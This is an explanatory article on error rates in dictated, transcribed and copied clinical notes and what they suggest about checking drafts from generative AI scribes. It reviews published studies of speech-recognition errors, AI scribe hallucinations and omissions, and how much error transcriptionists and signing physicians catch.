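# Errors in dictated and copied clinical notes as a precedent for generative AI scribes

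## How clinical notes are dictated, copied, drafted and signed

A clinical note records one contact between a patient and a clinician, including what the patient reported, what the clinician found and concluded, and what should happen next. Hospitals mostly keep these notes in an electronic health record (EHR), a computer system that also holds the patient's orders and results. For decades clinicians have dictated many of their notes to speech recognition software, which transcribes speech word for word but sometimes produces a wrong word that still reads naturally. Clinicians also reuse text from older notes and copy old mistakes along with it. In the last few years, generative scribes, also called ambient AI scribes, have spread quickly. They record the consultation and use a language model to draft the note. Researchers have studied errors in dictated and copied notes for much longer than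 errors in AI drafts, so the older studies may offer clues about which checks on AI drafts will work.

Most people who rely on a clinical note were not present when the patient was seen. The next doctor reads it to learn what a colleague has already tried, and a pharmacist may check a prescription against it. Coders translate its wording into billing codes, and an auditor may later review the same wording. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public insurance programme Medicare, gives hospital inspectors a standard for records in its *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals* (2009). Under that standard, a complete record identifies the patient, supports the diagnosis, justifies the treatment, documents its course and results, and lets other clinicians continue the care. Courts use notes too. The federal rule on hospital records, *42 CFR 482.24*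 in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, names court orders and subpoenas among the few grounds on which a hospital may release the originals. Patients can often read their own notes online, and they are the only outside readers who can say that a note misreports what they told the clinician.

### One consultation, four routes

In an invented consultation, Ruth, who is 71, sees her doctor about a sore knee. She takes apixaban, a drag that makes blood clot less easily, and for two weeks she has also been taking ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely in someone on apixaban. The doctor recommends that she stop the ibuprofen. Ruth disagrees because nothing else helps, and they agree to meet again in a week. On her way out, she mentions two nosebleeds. A good note would record the disagreement and the nosebleeds.

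**Typing.** The doctor writes the note from memory, during the visit or at the end of the morning. No recording exists, so he can check the note only against what he remembers, as can Ruth if she ever reads it. Typed notes leave out a lot. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites nursing research in which 50.5% of the patient problems that came up in conversation never reached the record. The doctor could easily leave out the nosebleeds here without any software error.

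In **front-end dictation**, the clinician dictates into the record and corrects the text alone. After Ruth leaves, the doctor dictates his summary of the visit, the words appear on the screen, and he fixes any errors he notices before saving. He may misstate what was said in the visit, and the software may then transcribe his dictation incorrectly. Only he is in a position to catch either kind of error, and he may not have much attention to spare for it. *The digital scribe* (Coiera, Kocaballi and colleagues, 2018) points out that speaking uses the same working memory as problem solving, whereas practised typing leaves more of it free.

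In **back-end dictation**, software drafts a note from a recording of the doctor's dictation, a medical transcriptionist edits the draft while listening to the recording, and the doctor signs it. Medical transcriptionists are trained to type or correct dictated notes from audio. The transcriptionist can replay an unclear phrase as often as she likes, and if she still can't make it out, she leaves a marked blank for the doctor to fill. But she has only the dictation, so if the doctor forgot to mention a symptom such as nosebleeds, she can't tell that it is missing.

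Doctors check the note later, when their memory of the case is less fresh. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes through this process at two US health care organisations. The edited text came back in a median of about an hour. Physicians then took a median of more than 23 hours to sign, and the slowest signature took 146 days. Other staff could read the notes before they were signed.

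With a **generative scribe**, a microphone picks up the whole conversation, so nobody dictates the note. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript that labels who said what. A language model then drafts the note from the transcript, and some products also use material from the patient's existing record. The doctor reviews the draft and approves it.

Dictation has no equivalent of the step from transcript to draft. Coiera and colleagues explain that a transcription system tries to reproduce every word, while a summarising system has to select what matters and restate it. A summarising system can therefore make errors that a transcription system mostly can't. It may treat a remark about nosebleeds, made at the door, as small talk and leave it out. This is an omission, which from here on means something relevant that was said but is missing from the note. The system may also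 add a knee examination that never took place. This is a hallucination, a statement in a generated note that nothing in the consultation supports.

The doctor can check this draft against his memory of what was said, though he is now reading sentences he didn't compose. O'Kane and colleagues describe the change as a move from "author to editor". Ruth can also check it if she sees the note. The recording would settle most questions, and it is a better recording than dictation produced because it includes the nosebleeds. But it may no longer be available, since products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and the guidance for England favours automatic deletion where appropriate. Some services pay a human scribe to review the drafts, but ordinarily nobody is assigned to listen to the audio.

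However the doctor produces the note, it can also contain text that nobody spoke that day. Copy-forward means reusing text from an earlier note in a new one. A template supplies ready-made headings and phrases, such as the findings of a normal knee examination, and the clinician is supposed to change any that don't fit. A recording of Ruth's visit would be little help in checking a copied sentence that a colleague wrote two years earlier.

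### What a signature attests

All four routes end with the signing clinician, who approves the note and is responsible for its content. CMS told hospitals in 2009 that each author must take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs, or their responsibility, and that it is accurate. Under the same guidance, a doctor cannot approve a dictation before it has been transcribed, and a hospital cannot treat a doctor's silence after a deadline as approval.

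The specific action can be pressing a single computer key. The guidance contains no procedure for checking the text and no instruction to go back to a recording. A signature therefore establishes that a named person had the finished text available and accepted responsibility for it. Researchers have had to measure separately whether signers read the text, and how carefully.

AI drafts have not shifted this responsibility. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a Medicare document dated July 2025 requires the clinician's signature on records transcribed by another party, including AI or dictation software. Noridian, a company that handles Medicare claims, takes the same approach to human scribes. Its *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements* says that the scribe need not sign and that the clinician's signature affirms that the note "adequately documents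 the care provided", which is a weaker claim than saying the note is accurate. In England, *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHS England wrote to general practitioners in June 2025 that liability for AI scribes sits with the individual user or the practice.

### Fluent errors, and three ways to count errors

A fluent error is a false, altered or missing statement in text that reads normally, so neither spelling nor grammar gives it away. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a physician dictated that the patient "disagreed with this recommendation", and the software wrote that the patient "did agree" with it. If the same error occurred in Ruth's note, the next doctor would read that she had agreed to give up ibuprofen. Other errors are easier to catch. When a transcriptionist in the same study typed that a doctor had "counseled hom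 on risk of infection", any spell-checker would flag "hom", and a reader would know it should be "him".

To count errors, researchers need a reference to compare the note with. Zhou and colleagues had a trainee make a new transcript of each recording, playing it repeatedly and at different speeds, and then had two annotators mark every place where the note differed from that transcript. On a subset of 33 notes, each annotator missed about a fifth of the errors the other had marked, so published error counts are probably a little low.

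Three measures come up again and again in this research:

- *Errors per 100 words* divides the number of errors by the number of words in the reference transcript and multiplies by 100. Speech engineers use much the same sum under the name "word error rate".
- *Errors per note* divides the number of errors by the number of notes.
- *The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error* leaves trivial slips aside and counts notes.

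A clinically significant error is, roughly, one that could plausibly change how a reader understands the note and so affect care, but each study sets its own definition. Zhou and colleagues used a broad one that included indirect effects, such as a wrong bill or a weakened position in a lawsuit. Two physicians judged the errors independently and agreed in 85.7% of cases. They judged what an error could do, so a clinically significant error is not evidence that any patient came to harm.

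The three measures can disagree about which notes are worst. Suppose three clinics each hand over ten notes:

| Invented clinic | Words per note | Errors in all ten notes | Errors per 100 words | Errors per note | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| C | 500 | 15 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

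Clinic A has the most errors per 100 words (20 errors in 2,000 words). Clinic B has the most errors per note, largely because its notes are five times as long as Clinic A's. Clinic C has the fewest errors on both measures, but four of its ten notes could mislead a reader about something important. The share of affected notes is also an incomplete measure, because it counts a note with six dangerous errors the same as a note with one.

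Real notes can also contain more errors without being more likely to contain a clinically significant one. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, signed discharge summaries had 0.4 errors per 100 words (2.2 per note), while signed office notes had 0.1 (0.6 per note). But clinically significant errors appeared in similar shares of the two groups, affecting six discharge summaries (8.0%) and seven office notes (8.4%). Most of the extra errors in the discharge summaries were not clinically significant.

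Errors are harder to count in notes drafted by generative scribes, because these notes should leave out most of the conversation and have no reference text to match. A dictated note should match the dictation almost word for word, so any difference may be an error. For drafted notes, some researchers therefore count hallucinations as a share of the sentences in the note, and omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcript. Neither figure can be compared directly with errors per 100 words.

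### From transcriptionists to scribes

Doctors were dictating notes for transcriptionists to type long before computers could help. Speech recognition has been considered for this work since the 1980s. With back-end systems, transcriptionists edited the software's draft, which was faster than typing the note themselves. Front-end systems removed the transcriptionist, and by 2018 Zhou and colleagues observed that many hospitals were adopting them. They warned that errors might increase if clinicians, who were already short of time, could not edit the notes properly. Some North American clinics instead put a human scribe in the consulting room to write the note while the doctor talked to the patient. Coiera and colleagues used these human scribes as the model for a digital scribe, but in 2018 they still described automatic summaries of consultations as a subject for research.

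By June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic, the country's largest EHR supplier, belonged to a health system that had installed an ambient scribe or was installing one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Surveys of doctors give lower numbers, because many doctors may never use the scribe their hospital has bought. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of US physicians using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category wider than scribes, rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in early 2026.

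British estimates of scribe use depend heavily on which doctors are surveyed. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 general practitioners in September and October 2025, and 40% were using a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. About a month earlier, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* said they were using one. The two teams recruited through different online panels, and Derksen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs had too many young and male doctors. The true share in late 2025 could lie anywhere between 14% and 40%.

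## How speech recognition writes wrong words that read well, and how often

All four routes except typing use speech recognition and can introduce its errors into a note. Some of these errors are gibberish, which a doctor who glances at the screen will spot. Many others are ordinary words in a grammatical sentence, because of how the software chooses between possible wordings.

### Choosing between possible wordings

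Speakers run words together and swallow their endings, so several different sentences can fit the same stretch of sound. The standard way of choosing among them took shape in the 1970s and 1980s at IBM, AT&T and elsewhere, according to the handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* (2013). The software looks for the sequence of words that is most probable given the recording. Engineers call the words W and the recorded sound X, and they split the calculation into two parts:

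P(W | X) is proportional to p(X | W) × P(W)

The first part, P(X | W), measures how well the recording matches the sound of those words. It comes from an acoustic model trained on recorded speech. The second part, P(W), measures how likely the words are as text, regardless of the recording. It comes from a language model trained on written text.

The software cuts the sound into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long. The acoustic model scores the speech sounds that each slice could contain, and a pronunciation dictionary links runs of sounds to words. As the software builds candidate sentences from these words, the language model raises or lowers their scores. There are too many candidates to keep, so the software drops low-scoring ones along the way and writes out the one with the highest score.

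A 1994 thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, illustrates this with "teach" and "peach", which sound almost the same. Nouns follow articles far more often than verbs do, so if the previous word was "a" or "the", the language model gives "peach" a much higher probability. In this example, that helps the system choose the right word.

It can also replace a correct word with a wrong one. The table shows how software could turn "disagreed" into "did agree", as it did in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The scores are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

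| Candidate wording | Fit to the sound | Likelihood as text | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient disagreed with | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 |
| The patient did agree with | 0.30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| The patient this a greed with | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

"Did agree" fits the recording only half as well as "disagreed", but it is three times as likely as text in this example, so the software writes it. "This a greed" fits the recording nearly as well as the true wording, but the language model rates it as extremely unlikely text. If the doctor had pronounced the "s" more clearly, the fit of "did agree" might have fallen to 0.10 and its product to 0.6, and the software would have written the right word.

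The language model therefore removes most of the nonsense, and the errors that remain tend to read well. It also favours whatever people usually write, which improves accuracy on average but makes errors more likely when the important fact in a note is unusual, such as a patient refusing treatment.

A traditional recogniser can only write words in its vocabulary, which causes another kind of error. When a speaker uses a word that is missing, the software usually writes a series of shorter words that sound similar, as *Techniques for Vocabulary Expansion in Hybrid Speech Recognition Systems* (2020) explains. Zhou and colleagues found errors that look like this. "Lamotrigine", an epilepsy drug, became "layman will try", and the Camry a patient had been driving became "an Academy". A reader would probably notice these errors, but a spell-checker would not, because each word is spelled correctly.

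Newer recognisers rely less on fixed word lists. *MedASR* (Wu, Variani and colleagues, 2026) describes a dictation model of the same name, which Google released for anyone to use. It is a single neural network that builds its text from 512 word pieces. Software of this kind can spell a drug name that nobody put on a list, but it can also produce a word that doesn't exist. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports "flucocytosine" where the speaker had said "flucloxacillin", an antibiotic. The invented name looks like a cross between flucloxacillin and flucytosine, which treats fungal infections. A tired reader might miss the error, though a spell-checker with a medical dictionary would flag it.

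Favouring likely wording still helps these newer systems. When Wu and colleagues added a separate language model to MedASR, errors in family doctors' dictation fell from 6.7 to 5.8 per 100 words. Developers therefore have good reason to keep using language models, even though the models sometimes give a sentence the wrong meaning.

### What the errors look like in a note

Zhou and colleagues labelled each error by what had happened to the words and by subject, such as a medication or a diagnosis, and recorded whether it was clinically significant. Software can get a dictated sentence wrong by inserting, deleting or substituting words, and the researchers divided the substitutions further, mostly by likely cause. All the examples below come from the notes in their study.

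| Class of error | What the doctor said | What the software wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | "There is distal biliary obstruction" | "There is no distal biliary obstruction" |
| Deletion | Allergies: furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine, yellow dye | Allergies: yellow dye |
| Substitution, prefix | "Inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" | "Adequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" |
| Substitution, medication | Rapamune 4 mg daily | Verapamil 4 mg daily |
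| Substitution, number | "17-year-old female" | "70-year-old female" |
| Substitution, homophone | "serial high resolution anoscopy" | "cereal high resolution anoscopy" |
| Substitution, unclear speech | "to find a homeopathic provider" | "defined homeopathic provider" |
| Substitution, "nonsense" | "follow up in 3 to 5 d" | "neck veins are evaluated" |

Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. "Cereal" is obviously wrong, and a reader can check the age against the date of birth elsewhere in the record. The drug error is harder to spot. Rapamune helps prevent rejection of a transplanted kidney, while verapamil treats high blood pressure and some heart rhythm problems, but the two names share the sounds "rapam", and the dose carried over unchanged. A pharmacist might question the 4 mg dose, which is far below normal for verapamil, but a reader without that knowledge would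 see an ordinary prescription.

The bile duct sentence offers no such clue. A report could plausibly describe a duct as blocked or clear, so only the recording, the scan or the doctor's memory could show that "no" was wrong. Zhou and colleagues labelled very common English words as a single subject class, which they acknowledged may have hidden how often negations and pronouns went wrong. Pronouns seem to be a weak point outside medicine too. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), the software replaced pronouns most often, and swapping one pronoun for another nearly always changed the meaning. In a clinical note, writing "he" for "she" could attribute the patient's symptom to her husband.

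Deletions can be just as hard to see. The shortened allergy list looks like a complete list for a patient with one allergy. A doctor who relied on the list could prescribe gabapentin to someone who had reported an allergy to it.

The "nonsense" label is a little misleading, because such text can still read perfectly well. Zhou and colleagues used it for text so far from the dictation that they couldn't tell what had gone wrong. "Neck veins are evaluated" replaced the plan to see the patient again in three to five days. It could pass as part of a physical examination, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the plan was missing.

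### Counts from emergency departments

One study counted the errors in 100 signed notes that senior physicians in a teaching hospital's emergency department had dictated with speech recognition in the first half of 2012. Two emergency physicians, working independently, found 128 errors, or 1.3 per note, and 71 of the notes had at least one. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) includes this study in its review of 32.

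The physicians judged 19 of the errors critical, meaning that the error could affect the patient's care. These appeared in 15% of the notes, a figure that again measures risk rather than harm. The physicians attributed more than half of all the errors (69) to unclear pronunciation, and another 23 were deletions. If they worked from the text alone, as the study's description suggests, they probably missed some fluent errors, such as a missing "no", which is hard to find without a recording.

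Atiku and colleagues mistakenly list 71% in their results as the word error rate for emergency notes. It is the share of notes with at least one error, as they correctly say in their introduction. Notes with 71 errors in every 100 words would have been unreadable.

The emergency notes weren't compared with typed notes, so they can't show whether the doctors would have done better with a keyboard. Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018), in *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, tested that directly by repeating an experiment they had published in 2017. Each time, 35 emergency clinicians from Sydney hospitals completed set tasks in a commercial EHR, half of them with speech recognition and half with keyboard and mouse. The tasks included assessing a patient, ordering a test and writing a discharge note.

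| Errors | First experiment, speech | First experiment, keyboard | Second experiment, speech | Second experiment, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful | 138 | 32 | 137 | 26 |
| Potentially harmful, graded major | 50 | 13 | 43 | 9 |
| Linked to software, hardware or their connection | 92 | 2 | 98 | 1 |
| Typographical | 252 | 213 | 64 | 86 |

Speech produced more than four times as many potentially harmful errors as the keyboard in the first experiment, and more than five times as many in the second. The researchers counted every error that wasn't typographical as potentially harmful, then graded its possible effect on a patient. About half of the speech errors in the first experiment, and well over half in the second, got the lowest grade. In the second experiment, speech was also about 17% slower than the keyboard on the more complex tasks.

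Many of the speech errors had nothing to do with misrecognised words. Hodgson and colleagues linked 92 of them in the first experiment and 98 in the second to software, hardware or the connection between systems. The dictation software ran on the clinician's computer and the EHR ran in a remote session, so text and commands had to pass between them. A voice command could open the wrong part of the record or stop halfway, and text could land in the wrong field. The category may also include some misrecognised words, so it doesn't separate the two causes exactly. Still, quoting "138 against 32" as a measure of how badly the software recognised speech overstates the problem.

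Before the second experiment, the team tried to fix 33 problems it had found in the first. They rewrote voice commands to work from any part of the record, moved the EHR to a more reliable network, improved its connection to the dictation software, installed newer versions of both programs and turned on spell-checking. Typographical errors, counting speech and keyboard together, fell from 465 to 150, but other errors fell only from 170 to 163. Eleven kinds of error disappeared, including choosing the wrong patient, but increases in the remaining kinds nearly offset this.

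Spell-checking helped with misspelled words, but it could not catch a correctly spelled word in the wrong place or a correct sentence in the wrong field.

The second experiment makes the first more believable but doesn't independently confirm it, because the same team ran both, the second used newer versions of the same EHR and dictation products, and 13 clinicians took part in both. The tasks also involved navigating the record by voice, which dictation software does less well than transcribing long passages. Hodgson and colleagues suggested keeping the keyboard for menus and using speech for free text.

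### How accurate recognition is now

For a long time, researchers paid more attention to speed than to accuracy. The 2014 review *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* found only 14 studies to include and concluded that the software was less accurate than human transcription. Zhou and colleagues later examined the 33 studies in that review and another from 2016. Only 16 reported any error or accuracy rate, and many were small.

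Atiku and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely by setting, with the lowest error rates in dictated notes and much higher ones in conversations and emergency work. But their review leaves out conference abstracts and preprints, and speech engineers publish many of their results as preprints first. It also covers studies published from 2008 to 2025, so some of the products it describes are old, and recent tests are a better guide to current software.

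The surgical test by O'Kane and colleagues, published in October 2026, is the most useful of these studies for fluent errors. One of the researchers read 100 published surgical case reports aloud in a quiet room, and eight systems transcribed the recordings. Two reviewers then looked for errors that changed the meaning without being obvious to a reader. They called such an error clinically significant if it could mislead a reader about the patient and affect care. All eight systems made errors of this kind.

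| System | Errors per 100 words (median) | Transcripts with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 4.1 | 30% |
| Heidi Health | 5.4 | 54% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 9.3 | 53% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.3 | 48% |
| Tortus | 11.5 | 62% |
| Whisper | 11.7 | 44% |
| Dragon Medical One | 12.8 | 68% |
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 14.9 | 68% |

Heidi Health and Tortus are generative scribes, though the researchers tested only their transcription. Dragon Medical One, a dictation product for clinicians, did better on medical terms than on everyday English.

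The errors closely resemble those Zhou and colleagues had found in dictations from 2016. "Hypothyroidism" became its opposite, "hyperthyroidism". "Nodal metastasis" (cancer that has reached the lymph nodes) became "no metastases". A sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach, became a vasectomy. Numbers were a particular problem. One system changed a creatinine result, a measure of kidney function, from 0.57 to 9.57, which would suggest kidney failure. Another changed 300 mg of aspirin to 75 mg. Doctors prescribe both doses for different purposes, so the sentence still looks correct.

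Most of these errors would probably have done limited damage. The reviewers graded the harm each one could plausibly cause if somebody acted on it, and they put 53 of the 849 clinically significant errors in the two worst grades, severe harm and death. Medication errors were the largest group among those 53.

A low overall error rate didn't guarantee a safe transcript. Heidi Health made fewer than half as many errors per 100 words as Whisper, OpenAI's general-purpose recogniser, but the share of its transcripts with a clinically significant error was ten percentage points higher. That gap doesn't suggest that halving word errors halves the number of misleading transcripts, though with 100 transcripts per system it could be chance. For four of the eight systems, each additional 100 words roughly tripled the odds of at least one clinically significant error.

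*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) examined this mismatch more closely. Two clinicians compared 298 things patients had said with the software's transcriptions, and judged whether each difference would change their understanding of the patient's condition. The word error rate matched their judgements poorly, as did more sophisticated measures of similarity. In one of the paper's examples, "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding", which counts as one wrong word, the same as writing "a" for "the".

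The best result in the surgical test came from having a language model, GPT-5, correct GPT-4o Transcribe's text. The share of transcripts with a clinically significant error fell from 53% to 30%. GPT-5 removed 51 of the 89 such errors and introduced four new ones, including changing "malformation" to "malignant". It could repair "flucocytosine" because the report described an infection that flucloxacillin treats, but it couldn't repair "6%" where the speaker had said "60%", because both made sense in the sentence. The case reports are public and could have been in GPT-5's training data, which may have given it an advantage that it wouldn't have in a clinic.

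Error rates also depend heavily on the subject matter. A year earlier, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025) had tested ten systems on 200 orthodontic records in *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*. The systems' median error rates ranged from 3.7 to 33.9 per 100 words. Dragon Medical One made 24 errors per 100 words, about twice its rate in the surgical test. Dental terms often came out as everyday words. "Unerupted", for a tooth that hasn't come through the gum, became "uninterrupted", and "buccally", meaning towards the cheek, became "broccoli".

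Between 2% and 66% of orthodontic transcripts contained a clinically significant error, depending on the system. The system with the 2% rate used an older correcting model but was otherwise much like one that made such errors in 30% of surgical reports. The surgical texts were about 50% longer and contained more drug doses and laboratory results, which may explain much of the difference. A hospital should therefore test a product on its own notes to learn how it will perform there.

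Whisper also wrote text that had no basis in the recording, in 57 of the 200 orthodontic transcripts and 5 of the 100 surgical ones. Some of it was easy to spot, such as "Thank you for watching!", which presumably came from online videos in its training data. But some of the unsupported text in the orthodontic transcripts was plausible, such as an invented discussion of fillings. Recognition software can therefore add unsupported statements before a language model starts drafting a note.

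In both of these tests, people read prepared text aloud. Doctors who dictate without a script hesitate, correct themselves and speak fast. Wu and colleagues tested models on recordings of real dictation from physicians in four specialties. Whisper made 25 to 45 errors per 100 words, far more than in the surgical test, although the Whisper versions and scoring differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, made 10 to 21, and MedASR made 4.6 to 8.7.

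Those figures somewhat overstate MedASR's accuracy, because Google trained it on dictations from the same collection, though not from the same speakers. On a public set of recordings, its lead over Gemini was smaller, with 5.2 errors per 100 words against Gemini's 5.9. The researchers counted only word errors, so their results don't show how many dictations would have misled a reader.

### What goes missing from conversations

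Generative scribes need software that can recognize conversation, where error rates vary even more. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (Schuster, Trögele and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems sometimes made fewer than 3 errors per 100 words on German recordings of doctors taking patients' histories. Others did much worse, especially with medical terms and dialects. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) reports that four systems averaged 36 to 41 errors per 100 words on a deliberately varied set of recordings for breast cancer team meetings, and recovered only 52% to 60% of the important clinical phrases.

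Software that transcribes a conversation can also attribute words to the wrong speaker, which can't happen when a doctor dictates alone. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, the software misattributed 2.2% of the words, or about 48 per consultation. Most of the errors in assigning speaking turns didn't change the meaning, but about five per consultation did. If a doctor asks "Any chest pain?" and the transcript attributes the words to the patient, the question could be mistaken for a symptom.

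Patients' shortest answers are among the easiest for speech recognition to miss. Atiku and colleagues describe a test in which Google's and Amazon's systems misrecognized more than 90% of sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", usually by dropping or distorting them. In psychotherapy sessions, software missed about one in five depression-related terms and did worse when people talked about harming themselves. The review also found higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers.

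With dictation, the software doesn't need to recognize a patient's "uh-uh", because the doctor has already understood it and dictates a full sentence such as "she has had no chest pain". A generative scribe has to draft that sentence from the transcript. If the "uh-uh" is missing, the transcript contains the doctor's question but no answer.

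## What professional transcriptionists caught

In back-end dictation, a medical transcriptionist checks the software's draft against the recording before the doctor reads it. If the software drops a "no" or shortens an allergy list, the text may look fine, but the transcriptionist can hear the error. Zhou and colleagues measured how many errors remained after transcriptionists edited the drafts and after physicians signed them.

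### Three versions of 217 notes

In 2016, 144 physicians in at least 35 specialties dictated the notes at Partners HealthCare in Boston and University of Colorado Health. There were 83 office notes, 75 discharge summaries and 59 operative notes. The researchers compared the software's draft, the transcriptionist's version and the signed version of each note with their own transcript of the recording.

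| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | After the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Notes with any error | 209 (96%) | 126 (58%) | 92 (42%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (64%) | 32 (15%) | 17 (8%) |

(The paper prints 129 for the edited notes with any error, but 126 fits both its percentage and its breakdown by type of note.)

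Clinically significant errors fell by 91% between the draft and the edited note, from 468 to 41. By the time the physicians had signed, the number had fallen by about half again, to 21. Nearly two in three drafts contained at least one such error, compared with about one in seven edited notes and one in thirteen signed notes.

After editing, dictated notes had roughly the same error rate as typed notes, in which the same group had found 0.45 errors per 100 words in an earlier study. The comparison is loose because typed notes have no recording to check them against, and the group may have counted different kinds of error in the two studies.

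The transcriptionists' versions had far fewer errors on almost every subject. Medication errors fell from 186 to 15, and errors in numbers from 214 to 12. Errors in physical examination findings fell least, from 45 to 15, and the signed notes still had 15.

The physicians' review had more uneven results. It reduced errors in the "nonsense" class from 31 to 12, but deletions only from 174 to 133. A missing word may be harder to notice than a garbled passage because nothing on the page marks the gap. In one note, a physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed". The software left out "as needed" and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back, so the signed note had the patient taking the drug every four hours whether or not it was needed.

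### Why 91% is not a catch rate

The researchers counted the errors in each version but didn't track individual errors between versions, so the figures are net changes. If the transcriptionists had corrected 430 clinically significant errors and introduced three, the totals would be the same as if they had corrected 427 and introduced none. They did introduce some errors, such as the "hom" in an earlier example. Physicians also added information to 59 notes and deleted it from 37, so a few errors may have disappeared with the deleted text.

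The transcriptionists' 91% and the physicians' 49% aren't directly comparable, because the physicians were reading text that had already been edited. The remaining clinically significant errors were rare, about one for every five notes, and probably harder than average to spot, since a trained editor with the recording had presumably missed most of them. The physicians may also have read less carefully because they knew about the editing. They never saw the raw drafts, so the study doesn't show how many of the 468 errors they would have found alone.

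The reference transcript probably favoured the transcriptionists a little, because the trainee who made it had the edited note at hand while listening. When a word was hard to make out, the trainee could easily have heard what the transcriptionist had written, and a shared mishearing would have counted as correct. The team limited this risk by checking doubtful content against the medical record, for example by looking up a half-audible drug in the patient's medication list.

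Checking a transcript against the recording also misses the physician's own slips. If he says "left" but means "right", an accurate transcript repeats the mistake, and this method doesn't count it as an error.

All the notes went through one vendor's system at two organisations, and the quality of editing may vary from place to place. Drafts from one organisation, which the researchers didn't name, had slightly more errors than drafts from the other (7.6 against 6.6 per 100 words), though that difference could be chance. After editing, its notes had fewer errors than the other's (0.3 against 0.7). Only Partners supplied office notes, so the transcriptionists may not account for all of that reversal.

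### Reports that doctors corrected alone

Zhou and colleagues had no comparison group of notes that had not gone through a transcriptionist. Radiology can provide one, because radiologists dictate nearly everything they write, and many departments moved to front-end dictation while others still employed transcriptionists.

*Error Rates in Breast Imaging Reports* (2011), by Sarah Basma and colleagues, examined 615 reports that specialists at two Canadian hospitals had discussed at tumour meetings. Radiologists had dictated 308 to speech recognition software, and a transcription team had typed and reviewed the other 307. The researchers looked for major errors, meaning those that affected a reader's understanding of the report or the patient's management. A missing "no" or centimetres in place of millimetres would count.

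A Cape Town teaching hospital was using both speech recognition and transcriptionists to produce its radiology reports. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports in a multilingual South African teaching hospital* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) examined the first 300 reports of each kind from March 2010, about six weeks after the software had come into full use. One observer looked for errors, and three senior radiologists decided together which were clinically significant. They counted any error that could leave a clinician unsure of the meaning or affect how the patient was managed. Radiologists checked both kinds of report before signing, so the transcribed reports had an extra reader in the transcriptionist.

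The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, cites a study of radiologists in private practice in its 2015 safety notice *Transcription translates to patient risk*. In that study, 90% of speech-recognised reports contained errors before signing and 35% still did afterwards. A larger British study, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, found far fewer errors in both speech-recognised and human-transcribed reports.

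| Study | What it counted | Speech recognition, doctor edits alone | Transcriptionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basma and colleagues | Reports with a major error | 23% | 4% |
| du Toit and colleagues | Reports with a clinically significant error | 29 of 300 (10%) | 7 of 300 (2%) |
| du Toit and colleagues | Reports with any error | 77 of 300 (26%) | 28 of 300 (9%) |
| Private practice | Reports with any error | 35% after signing | 10% |
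| British study | Reports with any error | 56 of 1,160 (4.8%) | 15 of 727 (2.1%) |

The transcribed reports had lower error rates in every comparison, by a factor of between two and six. Basma and colleagues also report that speech-recognised reports were eight times as likely to contain a major error after they adjusted for the type of scan and the speaker's rank and native language. That figure is probably an odds ratio, which is higher than a ratio of percentages when errors are common.

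Breast MRI reports had the most major errors, 35% with speech recognition and 7% with transcription. Anabel Scaranelo, one of the researchers, suggested in Medical Xpress' *Error rate higher in breast imaging reports generated by automatic speech recognition* (2011) that this was because MRI reports are more complex and descriptive.

In the British study, however, the gap was less than three percentage points, and the researchers found no error that would have changed a patient's management. The worst errors left the meaning unclear, as in "the liver is empty-handed dense", but a reader would at least know to ask about a phrase like that.

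None of these studies assigned reports to transcriptionists or software at random. The Cape Town radiologists chose which to use, and they may have chosen differently for long or difficult reports. A transcriptionist who mishears a word writes something sensible in its place, and the software often does the same. If the reviewers in these studies worked from the finished text, they will have missed such errors with both methods, and it's hard to say which method that would favour.

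### Removing only the editor

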